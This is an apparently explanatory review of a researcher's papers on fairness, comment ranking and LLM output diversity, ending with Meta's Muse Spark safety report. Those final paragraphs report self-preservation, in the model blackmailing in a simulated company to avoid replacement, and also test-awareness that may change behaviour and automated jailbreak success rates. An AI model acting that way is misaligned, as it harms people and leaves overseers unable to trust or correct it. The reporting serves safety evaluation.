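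Between 10% and 30% of qualified patients got no place under any of the good models, depending on how the researchers generated those models. Their figures imply that a single model leaves out about 31%, so two-thirds of the patients it leaves out would get a place under another model in the best case, and almost none in the worst. Jain and his co-authors recommend a lottery for patients near the cut-off, which they found reduced the share of places going to qualified patients by only about 1%.

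### Color-blind racism

The hospital's model produced a racial disparity without any apparent intent to discriminate. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, Watson-Daniels (2024) argues that fairness researchers need to better understand how this happens. She observes that concern about racial bias motivated much of the field, yet it remains mostly disconnected from scholarship on racism. She wrote the paper alone, and it contains no experiments.

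She draws on *Racism Without Racists* by the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, who describes color-blind racism as an ideology that justifies racial inequality while appearing neutral. It has four "frames", or common ways of explaining inequality:

- Abstract liberalism applies ideals such as equal opportunity and individual choice without regard to history. For example, someone may oppose help for a group that was long excluded from jobs because everyone should now face the same rules.
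- Naturalization treats inequality as a natural occurrence. Someone may say that neighbourhoods are segregated because people like to live near others like themselves, and ignore discriminatory housing policy.
- Cultural racism attributes inequality to supposed defects in a minority's culture, where older racism cited biology.
- Minimization accepts that discrimination exists but holds that it no longer has much effect on people's lives.

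Watson-Daniels derives three principles for researchers. They should challenge work that disregards racial context. They should take the experience of minorities seriously, without assuming that every minority researcher is an expert on racism. They should also attend to the continuing harm from past discrimination instead of treating it as history.

She applies these ideas to the debate over fairness metrics. Many researchers test whether a model performs equally well across groups. Others have proved that a model can't satisfy certain metrics at once if the groups have different underlying rates of the outcome. Watson-Daniels argues that researchers often assume equal performance is a neutral standard, much as abstract liberalism assumes that identical rules are fair. She says they should consider why the groups differ and whether neutrality is the right goal. She doesn't propose a new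 metric, and she acknowledges that researchers in the field already largely agree that the choice of metric should depend on the policy goal.

Her more specific example is intersectionality, a concept that Black feminists and legal scholars developed to explain how overlapping systems of oppression affect Black women in ways that neither race nor sex alone captures. Citing the philosopher Youjin Kong, Watson-Daniels describes how fairness researchers reduced it to comparing subgroups such as Black women and White men. That simplification created the problem of whether a computer could check every possible subgroup.

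She also objects when researchers concerned only with racism write about "bias" in general. She warns that rearrest data can reflect heavier policing of Black and brown communities. Her earlier paper on risk estimates used rearrest data, so its results by race measure how often predictions of rearrest conflict, which may differ from how often predictions of reoffending would.

The paper relies on examples, and Watson-Daniels does not count how often the four frames occur in fairness research. Some neutral language may be used only because the same mathematics applies to sex, age or disability, as she accepts. Her account also centres on anti-Black racism in the United States.

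The strongest objection comes from the philosopher Derrick Darby, whom Watson-Daniels cites among the paper's limitations. Darby calls for moral arguments that hold regardless of how people explain racial inequality. If the case for changing a model depends on showing that racism caused a disparity, anyone who disputes the cause can reject the conclusion. Watson-Daniels leaves this for future work. She can reply in part that her account concerns a model's effects and doesn't require proof of racist intent, but it still relies on a history of discrimination to explain those effects. A firmer answer, from the hospital case, is that a programme for the sickest patients should not pass over a Black patient for a healthier White one, whatever the reason for the difference in their costs.

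Watson-Daniels helped analyse the data and write the paper for an earlier study that shows how a lack of context can distort a measurement. In *An analysis of emotions and the prominence of positivity in #BlackLivesMatter tweets* (2022), Field, Park and colleagues examined about 34 million tweets from the weeks after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. A standard word list for detecting emotion associates "police" with trust, which makes little sense in a protest against police violence. The researchers instead trained a language model on other posts labelled for emotion and adapted it with 300 labelled tweets about the protests.

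Anger was the most common emotion, appearing in more than 40% of tweets. But tweets with hashtags supporting the movement contained more positive emotion, such as hope and pride, and less anger and disgust than those with hashtags opposing it. Positive emotion was also correlated with in-person protests. Field and colleagues present this as evidence against the stereotype of angry Black protesters. The hashtags identified only 29% of the supportive tweets in a labelled sample, so the result may not hold for supporters who didn't use them.

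## Research on language models and public discussion

Watson-Daniels's doctoral work mostly concerned models that score people. Since 2024, she has co-written papers on systems that generate or rank text. One, on ranking online comments, deals with a problem much like the hospital programme's. A website can show only a few comments at the top of a page, so its choice of ranking method determines whose views others see.

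### How a language model learns to read specialist images

A model that can describe a holiday photo may fail to recognise a skin disease, so developers retrain it on specialist images. In *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes* (2024), Verma, Choi and colleagues asked which part of the model acquires the new skill. Watson-Daniels is the fourth of six authors on the paper, which appeared at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

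Verma and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, which has three parts. An encoder turns the image into numbers, a small "projection" network converts these into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. Researchers often assume that the projection translates the image's features for the language model. Verma and colleagues retrained either the projection alone or the projection and the language model together, on pictures of leaf diseases, textures, skin diseases and disasters. They then tested how well a separate classifier, trained only on the projection's output, could identify the images.

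On skin diseases, LLaVA's score (from 0 to 1) rose from 0.07 to 0.29 with a retrained projection, and to 0.49 when the language model was retrained too. The separate classifier's score fell from 0.31 to 0.22 with the retrained projection, and to 0.25 when both were retrained. The same pattern held on all four datasets. The researchers conclude that the language model identifies the specialist features, even when only the projection changes. The new projection seems to help the language model use what it already knows, without making the disease easier to recognise in the projection's output. They tested only one model, with one type of projection.

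### Choosing comments that represent readers

Many websites rank comments by civility, or by how well they appeal to people on different sides. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, warn that such rankings can hide legitimate views. They cite evidence that civility classifiers disproportionately flag comments in African-American English and comments about encounters with racism. Watson-Daniels is the fourth of the paper's five authors, all at Meta. It appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

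Their remedy is a guarantee from the theory of committee elections called justified representation. Suppose a website has n readers and space to highlight k comments. Any group of at least n/k readers who all approve of some comment in common deserves representation. With 100 readers and 10 places, for example, such a group needs at least 10 members. The guarantee holds if every such group has at least one member who approves of at least one highlighted comment. If Aᵤ is the set of comments that reader u approves of and S is the set of highlighted comments, then for every group G:

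if |G| ≥ n/k and all members of G approve of a common comment, then Aᵤ ∩ S ≠ ∅ for some u in G

The following example, adapted from the paper, has twelve readers and three places. The same two readers, one from each side, approve of comments 3, 4 and 5.

| Comment | Left-wing readers who approve | Right-wing readers who approve | Diverse approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
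| 3, 4 and 5 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1/6 each |

"Diverse approval" is the lower of the two sides' approval rates. A website that ranks by this score highlights comments 3, 4 and 5, and ten of the twelve readers see nothing they approve of. This breaks the guarantee, because five left-wing readers approve only of comment 1, and a group needs four members (12/3) to deserve representation. To meet the guarantee, the website must highlight comment 1 and, for the same reason, comment 2. The last place can go to comment 3, 4 or 5, and every reader then sees something they approve of.

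The guarantee lowers total diverse approval from 3/6 to 1/6. Revel and colleagues define the price of the guarantee as the best total score without it divided by the best total score with it, which is 3 here. In the worst case, the price is k for diverse approval and has no upper limit for a classifier that uses only a comment's text.

The price is much lower if readers fall into a few groups and each group agrees on at least one comment. With g groups, the website can give each group one comment that all its members like, then fill the other k − g places with the highest-scoring comments, so the price is at most k/(k − g). This limit is 3 for two groups and three places, as in the example, but only 1.25 for two groups and ten places, which means the score falls by at most 20%.

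The researchers tested the guarantee on comments about campus protests and the right to assemble. The comments came from two sessions of about 300 participants each on Remesh, where people answer questions and vote on each other's answers. For each of ten questions, the researchers selected eight comments using three different scores. Engagement was the number of people who approved of a comment, and diverse approval compared approval among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants. The third came from Perspective API, a set of Google classifiers that rate text for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.

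| Score | Questions where the guarantee already held | Unrepresented people, before | Unrepresented people, after | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 3 of 10 | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Diverse approval | 5 of 10 | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Perspective API | 10 of 10 | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

People are "unrepresented" if they approve of none of the eight comments. When comments were scored by engagement or diverse approval, the guarantee cut the number of unrepresented people by more than two-thirds and lowered the score by only about 5–6%. The algorithm first picks comments until the guarantee holds, then fills the remaining places by score. The first step never took more than two comments, which left at least six places for high-scoring ones.

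The algorithm lowered the Perspective API score by a factor of 1.18, or about 15%, because it builds a new selection without first checking the existing one. The top eight comments already met the guarantee on every question, so a website could have kept them and avoided the drop.

Participants voted on only a small set of comments, so the researchers used Remesh's predictions of how they would have voted on the rest. The researchers also re-ranked old comments without showing the new rankings to readers. "Engagement" in the study therefore means predicted approval, and the experiment can't show whether people would click, reply or stay on the site. Revel and colleagues recommend live trials before any website adopts the method.

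With 300 readers and eight places, the guarantee covers only groups of at least 38 members, and it is met if one member approves of one highlighted comment. It protects readers, not authors, so a comment in African-American English benefits only if enough readers approve of it. It also doesn't cover the order of the highlighted comments. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes a stricter aim for rankings, under which a fifth of participants would get about two of the top ten ideas and four of the top twenty, if they agree on that many.

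One advantage is that a website doesn't need to know anyone's race or politics. The groups are based on what people approve of, and can differ between an article on a city budget and one on basketball. Revel and colleagues argue that this may suit intersectionality better than checking every combination of demographic traits, which can produce groups with nothing meaningful in common. Watson-Daniels had criticised the subgroup approach in her paper on race, but all five authors make the argument here.

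### When varied answers help and when they harm

Language models often give very similar answers when asked the same thing repeatedly. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue that whether this is a problem depends on the task. A user who asks for several jokes doesn't want five knock-knock jokes, but a question about the largest Spanish-speaking country should get the same correct answer every time. A method that encourages variety on every task could lead a model to invent facts.

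Watson-Daniels is the last of seven authors, and the corresponding author, on a paper that first appeared as *LLM Output Homogenization is Task Dependent*. The authors had changed its title by April 2026. The first author, Shomik Jain, who also led *Allocation Multiplicity*, did the work as an intern at Meta.

They divide tasks into eight categories and specify what should vary in each:

| Category | Example | What should vary |
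|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Name the largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random generation | Roll a make-believe die | The option chosen |
| Problem with one solution | Count the divisors of 196 | The method |
| Open-ended problem or design | Design a comfortable, energy-saving room | The solution or method |
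| Encyclopedia inquiry | Explain why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Creative elements such as plot or tone |
| Advice or opinions | Suggest a Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint |

The researchers measure "functional diversity", meaning whether a user would see two answers as meaningfully different for the task. A language model judges answers in pairs using the definition for the relevant category, and the researchers then count how many of five answers are functionally different.

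To check this against human opinion, they asked 22 people to label 105 pairs of answers as "same" or "different". Half of the people saw the category definitions and half did not, and the two groups' majority verdicts largely agreed. The model judges' verdicts had a correlation of 0.90–0.94 with those of the people who hadn't seen the definitions, compared with 0.78 for a general measure of meaning and 0.63 for a measure based on vocabulary. For creative writing, however, two of the three model judges did worse than the general measure of meaning. Each category had only 15 pairs, and the study left out maths problems because the participants lacked the training to judge them.

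To vary its responses in ways that suit the user's request, the model first classifies the request and then receives an instruction for that category. For a maths problem, the instruction is to keep the answer but change the method. For a story, it is to change elements such as genre, theme or point of view. The model can write several responses at once or one by one, with access to the earlier ones.

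Jain and colleagues tested this on 344 requests and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. On questions with one correct answer, general requests for "different" responses produced about two different answers on average. The new method produced one answer with all three commercial models. On maths problems, it produced two or three solution methods, while general requests did not produce varied ones. It also increased variety on all four kinds of open-ended task. It made no significant difference for tasks with several correct answers or for random generation, where the meaning of "different" is already clear enough.

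Earlier research had suggested that greater variety lowers quality. Jain and colleagues found a large trade-off when they measured variety by vocabulary and quality with a general scoring model. The trade-off became negligible for GPT-4o when they measured functional diversity instead and graded each answer against a checklist written for the request. It was more noticeable for the two smaller open models, perhaps because those models categorized only about half of the requests correctly, compared with 82–86% for the commercial models.

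A consistent answer can still be wrong. Nearly all the single-answer questions came from a test so hard that GPT-4o gets fewer than 40% right, so a model that repeats one answer five times will often repeat a mistake. The researchers found that their method often maintained or improved accuracy compared with ordinary sampling. But instructing a model to keep its answer the same may remove a useful warning, because conflicting answers would give the user a reason to check. Watson-Daniels's earlier work on predictive multiplicity treats disagreement between good models as a reason to look more closely at a case. Disagreement between one model's answers could serve the same purpose, though the paper doesn't make this connection.

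### Meta's safety report

Meta used this framework in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which lists Watson-Daniels among its contributors. Muse Spark scored 0.21 for variety on open-ended tasks, or roughly one distinct answer for every five responses, the highest of four models. It scored 0.67 for consistency on tasks that Meta thought should have one answer, behind Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.81. Meta's test departs from the paper by rewarding consistency on encyclopedia questions, for which Jain and colleagues wanted different factual perspectives. Watson-Daniels did not necessarily run the test, since the report also lists Maximilian Nickel and Candace Ross, two of her co-authors on the paper.

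Most of the report concerns whether Muse Spark was safe to release. Meta had said it would use such reports to explain its launch decisions and disclose remaining limitations. Meta assessed three kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. It rated the chemical and biological risk as "high" without safeguards, because it couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help someone carry out an attack. With safeguards, including refusals and monitoring for persistent misuse, it rated the risk "moderate or lower". The deployed system refused 98% of requests in one test on dangerous biology and 99.4% in another on chemical agents.

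In a broader test of Meta's content rules, automated attackers that adapted over several messages got past Muse Spark's refusals 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.6% for GPT-5.4. The test covered many kinds of harmful content and left out the Meta AI app's extra safeguards, so it doesn't measure how easily a user could get help with a weapon.

Meta also rated Muse Spark's cyber and loss-of-control risks "moderate or lower", partly because the model lacked the necessary abilities. But in a simulated company where harmful acts such as blackmail were the only way for the model to protect its goals or avoid replacement, it took them in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta notes that Muse Spark doesn't act as an autonomous agent of this kind in its app. Because the rating depends partly on the model's limited abilities, it may not apply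 to a stronger model. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the next version separately.

The safety research group Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. A model that recognises tests might behave well only during them. Meta found that test recognition had a statistically significant effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 alignment evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision. Meta could detect this recognition only when it appeared in the model's written reasoning, so the true extent may be greater.

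These are Meta's conclusions, and the report doesn't attribute any to Watson-Daniels personally. Her website lists alignment and safety among her research areas, alongside fairness and transparency, but doesn't explain her views on them. Her page at the Knight First Amendment Institute has a short biography but no essay or talk. Neither page contains a statement on catastrophic AI risk.
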